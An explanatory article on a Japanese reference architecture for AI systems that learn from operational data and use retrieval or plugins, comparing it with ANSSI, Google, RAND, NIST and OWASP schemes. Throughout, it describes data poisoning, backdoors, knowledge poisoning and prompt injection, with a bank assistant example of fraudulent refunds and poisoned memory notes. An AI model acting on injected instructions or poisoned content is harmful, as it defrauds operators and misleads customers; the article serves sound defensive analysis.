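# A reference architecture for AI systems that learn from operational data and use plugins or retrieval

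## Models, systems and attack surfaces: the basic terms

A reference architecture for AI systems is a general plan of the parts that many such systems share and the data that moves between them. Security analysts use such a plan to locate attacks by finding the part an attacker can reach and following the data from there. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026) includes one in which developers train a model in one environment and the finished model serves users in another. Data from the running system flows back into training, and the running model draws on stored documents, outside sources and plugins that connect it to other systems. Both arrangements make a system more useful but also give outsiders new ways to influence it.

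### The model and the system around it

An AI model is a trained network, consisting of its structure and its weights (the numbers set during training). An AI system is an information system that includes one or more AI models. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), an extended version of the institute's guide, defines an AI system the same way.

A file of weights does nothing on its own. In an online shop's customer assistant, for example, the shop's application collects a customer's question, adds some instructions, sends the text to the model and then uses the reply, perhaps by showing it on a page or running it as a command to the order database. If the assistant gives one customer another customer's address, the fault may be in the weights, because the model memorised the address during training, or in the application, because the shop's programmers let the model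 look up records unrelated to the question. New access rules would fix only the second fault.

Developers usually set the weights in stages. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled data, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). Typically, the model sees part of a text and predicts the rest. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the true continuation more probable, and repeats the process with the next piece of text. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (weights, for most purposes) may need 11 trillion tokens of text, where a token is a word or part of one. Developers therefore collect much of their data from the public web, where they have little control over what others have written.

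Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset, often one of questions paired with good answers. It costs far less than pre-training. One method keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) reports that this cuts the number of trained weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000, with a small loss in quality. This makes it easier for an operator to repeat the fine-tuning regularly.

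Inference means running a trained model to get an output, and it ordinarily doesn't change the model's weights. Any other information the model uses comes from its context, which is all the text or other input it receives for one response. In NIST's example of a financial assistant, the context contains the developer's instruction to be helpful and concise, an earlier question and answer about the net income of a company called ACME, a new question about ACME's cash flow, and two documents on ACME's results that the application has fetched. The model receives all of this as one continuous input.

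If we set aside the element of chance in how a model picks its words, the whole arrangement fits in a line:

output = *f*(*w*, *c*)

Here *w* stands for the weights, *c* for the context and *f* for the computation that the network's structure determines. Training changes *w*, but during inference *w* stays constant and only *c* changes each time.

### Knowledge in weights and knowledge in context

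Suppose the shop cuts its refund period from thirty days to fourteen. The model cannot have learned this in pre-training, because the knowledge it gained there is static and limited to the training data (*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, 2026). The shop can train the model further, so that the new period enters the weights, or put the current refund policy into the context whenever a customer asks about refunds.

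The usual way to do the latter is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application searches for relevant passages and places them in the context before the model answers. The passages may come from internal knowledge, meaning documents and records stored within the system, or from external knowledge such as the web. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, RAG has become the default for companies that want answers about documents the vendor did not use to train the model.

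OpenAI's guidance to developers, quoted in *Fine Tuning Vs. Training*, compares fine-tuning to studying for an exam a week away and putting a passage in the context to taking the exam with open notes. It recommends fine-tuning for teaching tasks and styles and rates it "less reliable for factual recall". Research results are more mixed. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) cites one experiment in which models learned only a limited amount from fine-tuning on questions and answers about recent news. It also cites work that found large gains from fine-tuning and further gains from combining it with retrieval, and that found it important to show the model each new fact in many different wordings. Fine-tuning can evidently add facts, but a model may well not learn a fact that the training data mentions only once. Better scores after training on question-and-answer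 pairs are also hard to interpret, because the model may have learned the expected form of an answer along with the facts, or instead of them.

For security, how well a model recalls a fact matters less than how long the fact stays and how anyone gets rid of it.

| | Knowledge in weights | Knowledge in context |
|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | Until further training changes it or the operator replaces the model | For one response; the application has to supply it again for the next |
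| How to correct it | Fine-tune on corrected examples, then test whether the old answer still appears | Edit the source document |
| How to withdraw it | Restore a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) from before the training, retrain without the data, or attempt machine unlearning | Delete the document or cut off access to it, and clear any copies |

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of selected training data from a trained model. Approximate methods can spare the developer a complete retraining, but an attacker may be able to make them fail. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists "failure of unlearning" among the possible effects of planted training data, based on work with image networks. Developers also have to find a bad example before they can remove its influence. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that weights are expensive to update and store knowledge only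 implicitly, which makes it difficult to trace a statement back to its origin. With retrieval, an application can record which passages it supplied for each answer.

Knowledge in context is the easier of the two to repair, but that also makes it easy to attack. Anyone who can edit the refund policy can change the assistant's next answer without a training run or any knowledge of machine learning, and a model given the wrong passage will repeat it. The context lasts for only one response, but the document behind it stays in the store and can mislead every customer who asks until somebody notices.

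### Diagrams, and who can write to each part

The US Department of Defense's *Reference Architecture Description* (2010) notes that "reference architecture" has many meanings in computing, and defines it as "an authoritative source of information about a specific subject area" that guides and constrains the design of particular systems. It gives people a common vocabulary and a pattern to check a real design against. Engineers who will build from a reference architecture need more detail than analysts who only want to compare designs. The Japanese reference architecture is one of the less detailed ones. Kiribuchi and colleagues collected attacks from published work, mapped each one to the part of the architecture it affects, grouped similar attacks, and linked each group to the damage it can do.

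The plan takes the form of a data-flow diagram, a drawing of where data comes from, what handles it and where it comes to rest. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* lists the ingredients:

- a process, which receives data and changes it or passes it on (a web service)
- a data store, permanent or temporary (a database)
- an external entity, which is outside the owner's direct control (a user)
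- a data flow, the movement of data among the other parts
- a trust boundary, where the level of trust changes along the way

Data-flow diagrams date from the 1970s. *Data Flow Diagrams 3.0*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, describes trust boundaries as a critical later addition that turned a general design drawing into a tool for security work.

A trust boundary is a line that data crosses when it moves from a less trusted source or zone to a more trusted one. The Open University's *What is Threat Modeling?* gives the example of the boundary between public resources and those accessible only from inside a company's network.

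To use the diagram, an analyst works out who can write to each part, directly or indirectly. In the shop's case, customers and suppliers are external entities, the application and the model are processes, and the refund policies, product descriptions and log of past conversations are data stores. Only staff can write to the refund policies. Every customer writes to the conversation log by typing. A less obvious risk is that the application copies the product descriptions every night from suppliers' websites, so each supplier, and anyone who breaks into a supplier's site, can write to that store. If the diagram omits an arrow, the analyst won't ask about that path, and Microsoft warns that teams who leave parts out risk deploying a system with vulnerabilities.

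NIST sorts attackers in much the same way, by what they control. An attacker with "training data control" can insert or alter training examples, and one with "model control" can change the weights. An attacker with "resource control" can change the documents and web pages the model takes in at run time. "Query access" is only the ability to send the model questions, which every customer of the shop has.

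Together, these openings form the attack surface. NIST's *attack surface* glossary entry defines it as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The shop's chat box is one such point, and so are its replies, since data leaves through them. The Japan AI Safety Institute divides attacks among four attack surfaces: training, model, input and output.

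Analysts describe the damage in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Data Integrity* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information. A lender's AI system breaches it if outsiders can work out from its answers that a certain person's loan history was in the training data. Integrity means guarding information against improper change or destruction. An employee violates it by secretly raising his own salary in the payroll records. Availability means timely and reliable access. An attacker can deny it to other users by sending a model inputs designed to use up as much computing time as possible.

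Integrity covers more in AI systems than the payroll example suggests. Kiribuchi and colleagues class a model's malfunction as a loss of integrity, so if an attacker causes a model to give the wrong refund period, that counts even when every record in the shop's database is still correct.

### Attacks through the weights and through the context

Four kinds of attack come up often in work on systems like the shop's. Data poisoning plants examples in training data to change what the model learns. A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small patch in the corner of an image or a particular phrase in a question. Knowledge poisoning plants content in the sources a running model consults, so that it answers wrongly. Prompt injection uses instructions to divert a model from its task. A user may type these instructions directly, or an attacker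 may hide them in content that the application fetches.

Data poisoning works through *w* and is a common way to create a backdoor. The effect persists after the attacker is gone, and a backdoor can also pass ordinary testing because the model behaves normally unless the trigger is present. Knowledge poisoning and prompt injection work through *c*.

Knowledge poisoning and prompt injection can be hard to tell apart. A supplier's page that gives a false guarantee period poisons the assistant's knowledge, while a page with a hidden instruction to send the customer's address to a stranger injects a prompt. One page can do both. NIST explains that prompt injection is possible because language models do not receive data and instructions through separate channels, a flaw like the one behind decades of attacks on databases. Kiribuchi and colleagues did not include knowledge poisoning among their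 eleven attack types. The Japan AI Safety Institute made it a separate type, one of twelve, in April 2026.

Now suppose the shop had fine-tuned its model once, on data its staff had checked, and the running model received only the shop's instructions and the customer's question. Pre-training data aside, a customer could spoil only his or her own answers, and a supplier could spoil none. But the real shop keeps operational data, which is everything the running system records: inputs, outputs, ratings, corrections and the results of actions. If it fine-tunes on that data every month, a sentence one customer types in March can affect the weights of the model that answers every customer in April. If its assistant also consults suppliers' pages while it runs, an edit to one of those pages can change the next answer. The question for any such system is what changes for the attacker and the defender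 when operational data returns to training and outside knowledge enters at run time.

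## The parts of the reference architecture and the data flows between them

The Japan AI Safety Institute first published its diagram of an AI system in March 2025, in a set of slides about known attacks. In June 2025, Kiribuchi and colleagues at the institute published a longer paper that uses the same diagram and defines its parts. The institute revised the slides in April 2026, changing the list of attacks substantially but the diagram only slightly. For example, retrieved information no longer has the label "RAG" in the diagram.

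The institute was founded in February 2024, and its secretariat is in Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency. It wrote the slides partly to supplement its guide to red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The diagram is therefore for people who plan such tests or assess risks, including people with no special knowledge of AI security. It leaves out networks and servers, and Kiribuchi and colleagues exclude federated learning, in which many devices train one model together, from the designs it suits.

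### The diagram in words

The diagram has two large boxes, with the training environment above and the operation environment below. Data generally moves from left to right.

In the upper box, the AI model developer supplies training data and a description of the model. The data goes into a training dataset. Training on this dataset produces a pre-trained model, and further training on a fine-tuning dataset produces a fine-tuned model.

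In the lower box, users, other systems and sensors send input to an application that contains a copy of the fine-tuned model. The application can consult internal and external knowledge, and a plugin connects it to what the diagram labels an "integrated system". Output goes to users, other systems and actuators, which are devices that act on the physical world. The architecture includes sensors and actuators because it also covers AI systems without a language model, such as the one that steers a driverless car.

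Two arrows join the boxes. Deployment takes the fine-tuned model down into the application, and continuous learning takes data from the running system back up into training. They form a loop, so data that enters the running system can later return to it as part of the model.

### A bank's support assistant

Suppose a bank has a support assistant that handles 100,000 chats a month, and users rate 2,000 of them. On the first day of each month, the bank fine-tunes the model on the previous month's rated chats and deploys the new version. The assistant retrieves passages from the bank's policy documents and from the web. It has one plugin that reads and sends email from the support mailbox and another that pays refunds.

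The bank licenses its pre-trained model from a vendor. The Japanese documents do not specify which model each round of fine-tuning should start from. This bank starts from the one in service, so April's model is March's model with further training.

| Part of the diagram | What it covers | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| AI model developer | Whoever supplies training data and the model's design | The vendor and the bank's own engineers |
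| AI model info | The network's structure, the training algorithm and its settings | The vendor's design, and the settings the engineers choose for fine-tuning |
| Training data and training dataset | Material for training, and a particular collection of it | The text the vendor gathered |
| Pre-trained AI model | The model after its initial training | The vendor's model |
| Fine-tuning dataset | The collection for further training | Last month's 2,000 rated chats |
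| Fine-tuned AI model | The model after further training | The version now in service |
| AI system user | Whoever gives the running system input or receives its output | Customers, and staff who upload policy documents |
| External systems, sensors and actuators | Other sources of input and other receivers of output | None (a driverless car has cameras and brakes here) |
| Input | What the model has to process | Customers' messages |
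| Application | The software around the model | The bank's chat software |
| Knowledge data and internal knowledge | Documents that users provide, and the store where the system keeps them | The policy documents |
| External knowledge | Sources outside the system that the application queries when it needs them | The web |
| Plugin and integrated system | A connection, and the system at the other end | The email plugin with the support mailbox, and the refund plugin with the payment system |
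| Output | The model's results, with any explanation | The assistant's replies |

The definitions in the first twelve rows and the last come from the appendix to Kiribuchi and colleagues' paper, which has no entry for "plugin". The diagram's caption includes the phrase "integrated systems connected via plugins", which suggests a link to other software, but elsewhere in the paper a plugin is also a way to reach stored documents. The difference matters to the bank because a plugin that only looks things up cannot pay out money.

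The term "AI system user" covers both a customer who types a question and an employee who uploads the refund policy, although the employee can change the answers that thousands of customers get. The diagram also does not mark trust boundaries, so an analyst who applies it to a real system has to split this actor into separate kinds of user and work out what each can write to.

### Following the data through the system

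The first data flow occurs long before the bank has an assistant, when the vendor gathers text, much of it from the public web, and trains the pre-trained model on it. The bank receives the model but not the dataset, so its engineers cannot search the data for planted examples. Everything the bank adds later builds on what the model learned at this stage.

Before launch, the bank fine-tuned the vendor's model on sample answers its staff had written. Since launch, it has used rated chats, so the training text now comes from customers and the assistant instead of staff.

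Deployment copies the new weights into the application. The diagram shows the fine-tuned model in both environments, connected by an arrow, with no testing step between them. A careful bank would add one, since this is its last chance to stop a bad model before it reaches customers.

Suppose that on 3 March a customer asks why the bank charged a $30 fee on a payment abroad, and wants the money back. The application puts the message into the context after the bank's own instructions. It supplies the message again at each later turn, so it stays in use until the chat ends. The application also saves the message in a chat log, which keeps it after the chat ends. The Japanese diagram has no such log, but the bank needs one to collect training data.

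The application next searches the policy documents for passages on fees and the web for the card company's rules. The bank can correct a mistake in a policy document, but it can only avoid a web page that is wrong. If the bank saves copies of web pages to make searches faster, its internal knowledge will include text written by outsiders.

The policy allows a refund in this case. The model writes a request with the account and the amount, and the application sends it through the refund plugin to the payment system. The payment system's response goes into the context, where it can influence what the model does next, so a plugin call moves data both ways. Clearing the context does not reverse a refund paid by mistake. Email adds another risk because anyone who knows the support address can send a message that the assistant will later read.

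The customer then gets a reply. Kiribuchi and colleagues count explanations as part of the output, and here the explanation might be the relevant passage of the fee policy. Someone who collects enough replies may learn about the stored documents, the training data or the model itself.

Finally, the customer rates the chat, and the bank adds it to the fine-tuning dataset for 1 April. The customer's words then slightly affect the weights used in all of April's roughly 100,000 chats. The dataset also includes the assistant's replies. If the assistant based one of them on a web page, the page's author has influenced the bank's training data without ever using the assistant.

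The Japan AI Safety Institute's slides label this last flow "Input Info", which at the bank would mean only what customers type. In their paper, Kiribuchi and colleagues describe it more broadly as data "obtained from operational activities". The broader description suits the bank, which also trains on replies and ratings.

The rating step also gives some customers far more influence than others. Customers rate only 2% of the bank's 100,000 monthly chats, and the bank leaves the rest out of training. A customer who has 20 chats in a month and rates them all accounts for 0.02% of the chats but 1% of the fine-tuning dataset. Training on every chat would remove this advantage, but the engineers would have fifty times as much text to check.

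The table below lists the flows in order. "Who can write to it" includes people who can write only indirectly, by putting text where the application or the model will pick it up.

| Flow | Who can write to it | Where the data lands | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data to pre-trained model | The vendor, and anyone whose web pages the vendor collects | The training dataset, then the pre-trained weights | As long as the bank builds on this vendor's model |
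| Fine-tuning dataset to fine-tuned model | The bank's engineers, and customers through their rated chats | The fine-tuned weights | From month to month, until later training overrides it or the bank restores an older checkpoint |
| Deployment | The bank's engineers | The application | About a month, until the next version replaces it |
| Input | Any customer | The context and the chat log | In the context, until the chat ends; in the log, until the bank deletes it |
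| Retrieved information | Staff who edit policy documents, and anyone who publishes a page that the web search finds | The context | One response, though the source stays until somebody changes or removes it |
| Plugin calls and their results | The model, and so anyone whose text is in the context; for incoming email, anyone who knows the address | The mailbox or payment system, then the context | Results last for the chat; a sent email or a paid refund lasts unless someone can reverse it |
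| Output | The model, and so anyone who has influenced its weights or context | The customer's screen and the chat log | As long as the customer or the bank keeps a copy |
| Operational data to fine-tuning | Customers who rate chats, and authors of web pages and emails that the assistant used in those chats | The next fine-tuning dataset, then the weights | In every later model that builds on those weights, unless further training overrides it |

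Outsiders can influence every flow in the table except deployment, where they can't add anything unless someone breaks into the bank's systems.

### Which attacks count

In both editions of its guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute assumes that the owner of an AI system already has ordinary cybersecurity in place, such as protection against unauthorised access to the network. The guide covers attacks that interfere with a model's training or inference, or that exploit or tamper with its inputs and outputs. Examples include data poisoning and model extraction (working out a model's properties from its answers). The guide excludes the theft of a model through a flaw in a network device, because the thief does not touch the model's training, inference, inputs or outputs.

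Whether the guide covers an attack depends on what the attacker interferes with, not how they got in. Suppose a thief steals a bank employee's password. If the thief uses it to copy the model's weights, the attack is outside the guide. If the thief uses it to raise the refund limit in a policy document, and the assistant then repeats the false limit, that is knowledge poisoning, which the guide covers. In both cases the stolen password is a matter for ordinary security, so a bank that relied on the guide alone would miss it.

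### How the authors arrived at their attack types

Kiribuchi and colleagues began with attacks that others had described in academic surveys, NIST's taxonomy, a Japanese guideline on AI quality, five recent conference papers and two widely used security lists. One list is MITRE ATLAS, in which the US research organisation MITRE catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems. The other is a top ten of risks for language-model applications from OWASP, an international software security group.

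Kiribuchi and colleagues then placed each attack on the diagram by the part it targets and the surface through which the attacker reaches it, and merged attacks that work in a similar way. For example, NIST has five separate entries for planting examples in training data, which differ in the attacker's aim (lower accuracy overall, an error on one chosen input or a backdoor) and in whether the planted examples have correct labels. Kiribuchi and colleagues merged all five into one type, data poisoning. Similarly, because "jailbreak" describes a result, a model that ignores its safeguards, they filed it under prompt injection, the technique that usually produces it.

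Finally, they linked each type of attack to the damage it can do. Data poisoning, for instance, can make a model malfunction or leak its training data. The first edition of the guide and the paper both had eleven types of attack and eleven types of damage.

Sorting by technique is practical for defenders because a single check on new training data can work against all five of NIST's entries. The list is much less helpful for judging how likely an attack is, because it records what researchers and journalists have published and is not presented as complete. In the 2025 paper, the only source for data poisoning that made a text model malfunction was a magazine article about a Microsoft chatbot from 2016. The other sources for that effect were experiments on images and on tables of data.

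### Twelve types on four surfaces

For the second edition, the Japan AI Safety Institute reviewed papers from the 2025 meetings of four large security conferences and added 64 of them. It also sorted the attacks by surface for the first time.

| Surface | Attack type | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Data poisoning | Plants examples in the training data |
| Training | Model poisoning | Alters the training program or the model itself |
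| Model | Code injection | Hides a program in a model file, which runs when someone loads the file |
| Model | Post-training model manipulation | Uses harmful fine-tuning, unlearning or pruning (cutting parts out of the network) to remove safeguards or expose training data |
| Model | Side-channel | Uses access to the hardware or shared computing resources to spy on the model or disturb it |
| Input | Evasion | Makes small changes to an input so that the model gets it wrong |
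| Input | Energy-latency | Sends inputs that take unusually long to process |
| Input | Prompt injection | Gives the model instructions that divert it from its task |
| Input | Knowledge poisoning | Plants content in the sources the model consults |
| Output | Model extraction | Works out the model's properties from its answers |
| Output | Training and reference information gathering | Works out from the answers what is in the training data or the stored documents |
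| Output | Prompt stealing | Reconstructs a prompt from what the model produced |

Model poisoning also belongs to the model surface, since an attacker can alter a finished model directly. The institute treats training as the main surface for model poisoning.

In a system that learns from operational data, the surfaces overlap. The Japan AI Safety Institute puts user prompts on the input surface and "inputs for continuous learning" on the training surface. The bank customer's message of 3 March is therefore on the input surface when the customer sends it and on the training surface four weeks later. If one team at the bank filters chats and another checks training data, each may assume that the other has dealt with the message.

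Plugins are harder to find because the institute does not name them in its description of any surface. The output surface covers what an attacker can learn from a model's answers, while the danger at the bank is that an answer triggers a payment. The guide covers damage done through a plugin elsewhere, mainly as an effect of prompt injection. It lists unauthorised actions under "system compromise" and changes to stored records under "internal data corruption". An analyst worried about fraudulent refunds should start there.

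### What changed, and why knowledge poisoning became a type of its own

The institute gave three types broader names. "Training data-related information gathering" became "training and reference information gathering", because researchers had shown that outsiders could also find out whether a RAG system's store contained a particular document. "Adversarial fine-tuning" became "post-training model manipulation", which includes unlearning and pruning. "Rowhammer", a way of flipping bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly reading nearby memory, became "side-channel", which also covers spying through a processor's cache and other shared resources.

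The institute also counts data reconstruction and knowledge poisoning as additions. Data reconstruction, the recovery of particular training examples, is a subtype of information gathering and was already in the June 2025 paper. Knowledge poisoning is the twelfth main type. The list of effects grew from eleven to fifteen with the addition of failed unlearning, output leaks, models that abandon their task, and models that refuse when they should answer.

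Knowledge poisoning was already known in 2026. MITRE ATLAS had an entry for "RAG Poisoning", which Kiribuchi and colleagues had matched to prompt injection. A month before the institute's second edition, Japan's communications ministry (2026) published *Guidelines on Technical Measures for Ensuring AI Security*, which likewise describes attacks through files in a RAG store as indirect prompt injection. A footnote adds that tampering with the data a RAG system consults can also be a form of data poisoning.

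In its announcement, *Updates on "Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems"*, the Japan AI Safety Institute explains that the new edition responds to recent conference papers. For knowledge poisoning, it cites five papers from 2025 in which attackers made a text model malfunction by adding reference data. Among these, *ImportSnare* is about assistants that write code, and *FlippedRAG* and *Topic-FlipRAG* are about shifting the opinions a model expresses.

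The separate type also serves a practical purpose. If someone changes the refund limit in the bank's policy from $50 to $500, a filter that searches retrieved text for hidden instructions will find none and let the false figure through. The bank would instead have to control who can edit the policy or compare the figure with another source.

The two types are still not clearly separated. An attacker can plant "blocker documents" that make a model refuse to answer. The institute classifies these as prompt injection, although the attacker needs the same access as for knowledge poisoning. Its definition of knowledge poisoning also mentions only internal knowledge, but a web page with a false exchange rate reaches the bank's assistant through the same kind of search and can mislead it in the same way. It therefore makes sense to count false pages in external sources as knowledge poisoning too.

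## Other ways to divide an AI system, and where two environments do not fit

The Japanese diagram's two environments help an analyst determine whether an attacker's text will end up in the weights or only in the context. Other security organisations divide the work into more phases or list the system's components, and some classify the attacks instead of the system. Their schemes show several things that the two environments do not.

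### Phases of work

*Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024), by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes a cycle of three phases: training, deployment and production. In the deployment phase, which the Japanese diagram shows only as an arrow, an organisation connects the model to its other software and tests it before users can access it.

The extra phase helps reveal an attack that is easy to miss with the two boxes of the Japanese diagram, which has no place for an outside testing firm. In one of ANSSI's scenarios, an attacker takes over an outside service that tests models before release and sends back a misleading result. If the bank paid a firm to test each month's model, a faulty model could reach customers after a false pass, even though the attacker had never touched the chats or the weights.

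ANSSI also considers who is responsible for each phase. An organisation might train its model in a public cloud and run it on its own premises, or outsource hosting, training and testing separately. ANSSI illustrates several ways of sharing responsibility and asks each organisation to assess the risks of the one it chose. A bank that pays another company to train its model, for example, should check that the company encrypts the training data and isolates it from other customers. ANSSI's architecture also includes administrators and auditors, whereas the Japanese diagram has only developers and users.

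ANSSI sometimes uses two phases instead of three. Its *Cybersécurité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle*, an undated definition in French, has a diagram showing only training and production. The diagram is similar to the Japanese one but adds hardware and software components. The definition treats training as part of the supply chain of a system in production, so anyone who compromises the training data also compromises the system. Two environments are enough to show this, but an organisation planning its tests needs the third phase.

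The US research organisation RAND uses four phases: design, development, deployment and operation. The flow chart in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, which RAND calls an operational view, starts before any training, with algorithms, data, people and computing power, so it prompts questions about staff and suppliers that the Japanese diagram does not. It shows the running system in much less detail. The operation column lists uses, such as automated decisions and integration into products, but has no parts for retrieval or plugins. RAND's description of the chart mentions repeated rounds of pre-training, fine-tuning and evaluation, but does not mention an arrow from operation back to development, which is the path that customers' chats take into the weights at the bank.

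Phases are also a weak guide to which protections a system needs. RAND groups security controls into 15 families, and 11 of them, including access control and logging, appear in all four phases. RAND repeats them on purpose, because the same control can require different choices in each phase.

### Components

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) includes a map of parts and risks. Google's *SAIF risk map components* sorts the parts into four areas:

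- data, including its sources and the steps that filter it
- infrastructure, including training code, storage and the servers that run the model
- the model, with the software that checks its inputs and outputs
- the application, with any agents or plugins it calls

Google gave the map's data to CoSAI, an industry coalition, in September 2025, according to CoSAI's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). The coalition now offers its own version.

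Google's *SAIF Risk Map* marks where each of 15 risks enters a system, where someone might notice it and where an organisation can reduce it. These are often different places. For example, data can be poisoned at its source without anyone noticing until the finished model gives a wrong answer. At the bank, staff who investigate a strange reply in April may have to look for the cause in a chat from March.

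SAIF includes storage and servers, so it covers the theft of weights from a badly protected server, which the Japanese guide leaves to ordinary cybersecurity. However, it has no separate part for operational data, and its examples of data sources are databases, software interfaces, web scraping and sensors. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* warns that someone could corrupt the user feedback loop by encouraging incorrect answers, but an analyst who used only SAIF's list of components could mistake the bank's rated chats for an ordinary database and overlook that customers write them.

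### Attacks instead of parts

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, is organised around attacks. As Kiribuchi and colleagues describe it, NIST first separates predictive systems, such as one that scores loan applications, from generative ones. It then sorts attacks by their objective, such as breaching privacy or making a system unavailable. Sorting by objective helps a bank that mainly worries about a leak of customer data. But one technique can serve several objectives, so some techniques appear more than once. Model poisoning, for instance, has three identifiers. Kiribuchi and colleagues make this criticism in defence of their own classification, but NIST's taxonomy does contain the duplicate entries.

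The 2025 version of OWASP's top ten for language-model applications includes prompt injection and leaks of the developer's instructions. Kiribuchi and colleagues consider the list clear and practical but note that it gives limited insight into what an attacker must be able to do. A team could use it to check a finished design, but would need a diagram to see which of its data flows each item affects.

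| Scheme | How it divides the subject | What it makes visible | What it hides or leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Two environments | The loop between use and training | Testing, ownership and hardware |
| ANSSI | Three phases | Tests before release, and who is responsible for what | Systems without a language model |
| Google | Four areas of components | The distance between a risk's cause and its symptoms | That users of the running system may write training data |
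| RAND | Four phases | The people, suppliers and computing power behind a model | Retrieval, plugins and the return of operational data |
| NIST | Type of system, then the attacker's objective | The different ways to reach one objective | The overlap between attacks that use the same technique |
| OWASP | A list of critical vulnerabilities | Urgent problems in language-model applications | The attacker's abilities, and other kinds of model |

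The Japanese diagram is the best of these for following operational data back into training. But it shows one place for training, one where the model runs, and a release in between, and some systems lack one or more of those parts.

### Federated learning

Suppose ten banks want to train a fraud detector together without sharing customer records. In federated learning, each bank trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server. The server averages the changes, updates the shared model and sends it back to the banks for another round.

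The ten banks have no common training dataset, and each can influence the weights directly because it routinely submits changes to them. If the server takes a plain average, a dishonest bank that wants to move one weight by 1 can add 10 to the change it reports. The server can limit the size of each change, but it can't check the change against the bank's records, because the banks chose this method to keep those records private.

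Kiribuchi and colleagues exclude federated learning because it needs its own analysis, and they are right. An analyst would have to replace the upper box with ten training environments and a server. The environments would send changes in weights to the server, which would send back new models. The lower box can stay, since each bank still runs the finished model inside an application.

### A model rented from another company

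Suppose the bank with the support assistant stops running its own copy of the model and rents one through a vendor's interface, as many organisations do. The vendor then owns both the training environment and the running model, even though the Japanese diagram places the running model inside the application. Every customer message and retrieved policy passage must leave the bank before the model can answer.

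The bank cannot inspect the training data or restore an old checkpoint unless the vendor allows it. Even if the bank does no fine-tuning of its own, its operational data, including its customers' data, may end up in the vendor's training. ANSSI warned in 2024 that most generative AI services on the internet collected what users sent and used it to improve their models.

Marking who owns each part and drawing a trust boundary wherever data passes between owners can fix the diagram. One owner label per box is too coarse, though, because some vendors let customers fine-tune a model through the interface. In that case, the bank chooses the dataset but the vendor runs the training.

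Ownership also affects who can fix a problem. Google's *Focus on Agents* lists both the creators and the consumers of a model as able to reduce leaks of sensitive data, but lists only the consumers for unintended actions by an agent. So the bank has to limit what its refund plugin can pay, in case the rented model requests a wrongful refund.

### Weights that change during use

At the bank, a message from 3 March can't affect the weights until 1 April, so staff have four weeks to find and remove it. In online learning, a model learns from its input in real time, so a message could affect the answer the next customer gets a minute later. ANSSI calls this "continuous learning" and advises against it where possible. The Japanese documents use the same phrase more broadly, to include periodic fine-tuning like the bank's.

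In online learning, the arrow from operation to training no longer crosses a boundary between environments, because there is no separate dataset to inspect or finished version to test. ANSSI's three phases do not fit online learning for the same reason. An analyst should replace the two environments with a single one in which input can change the weights directly. If the operator decides to hold the changes back and test them first, the two-environment division applies again, but this brings back the delay that online learning was meant to avoid.

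Learning on a user's own device is easier to accommodate. Suppose a phone's keyboard app adjusts a small model to its owner's typing, which affects only that owner's copy. The analyst can draw both environments as boxes inside the phone, or merge them if the model learns as the owner types, and add an arrow for the original model from the developer. The phone's owner or a thief can also attack the hardware. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists an attack that uses physical access to a device to extract information about its model. If the phones send their model changes to a server that combines them, the system uses federated learning, and the analyst needs the larger redesign.

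### An agent that keeps notes

Some agents save notes from one task and read them during the next. Their behaviour can change from day to day although nobody trains them. If *x* is the new text in the context at step *t* and *n* is the agent's notes, then, with chance set aside again:

output(*t*) = *f*(*w*, *x*(*t*) + *n*(*t*))

*n*(*t* + 1) = *n*(*t*) + whatever the application saves after step *t*

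The plus signs here mean adding text. The weights *w* are the same at every step, but the notes grow, and each output can influence later ones through the notes. If the bank's assistant saved the note "refunds under $200 need no check", it could apply that rule for months, and a test of the weights before release would not reveal the rule.

The Japanese diagram can almost represent memory, but only users add to its store of internal knowledge. It also needs a link showing that the application writes to the store, and labels showing whose conversations can lead to a note and whose answers that note can affect. Google treats memory as a separate component from retrieved documents. It warns that malicious data in memory can cause persistent attacks, and that poor separation between users is a further risk.

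A data-flow diagram also cannot show that an agent could leak a secret by reading confidential files and then sending email, even if it shows that the agent may do both. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a separate design for this problem. One part evaluates the agent's plan, considering what the agent has already done and the permissions of the people who delegated the task. Four others enforce the decision through controls on networks, identities, devices and data. Tallam has tested the core software but not a full system with a live agent. The design also controls an agent's actions but not the text it produces, so it would not stop a false note from making the assistant quote the wrong fee. It would be useful alongside the repaired diagram but would not replace it.

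### Whether the simple diagram is detailed enough

Kiribuchi and colleagues argue that their simplified diagram keeps "enough detail to analyze vulnerabilities realistically and practically", though they accept that it does not suit every design. All eleven of their attack types fit on the diagram, and the guide's second edition needed only small changes to it, which is some evidence that it has enough detail.

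That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the guide's scope excludes most attacks on the parts that the diagram omits. Some attacks within the scope are also hard to place on the diagram. The diagram does not show hardware, so the institute assigns side-channel attacks to the model, including those in which the attacker controls the software that lets several virtual machines share one computer. An analyst can see from this that the model's input may leak, but not that the attacker may be another program on the same machine. ANSSI, by contrast, considers the hardware and recommends that an AI system not share its graphics processors with other business applications.

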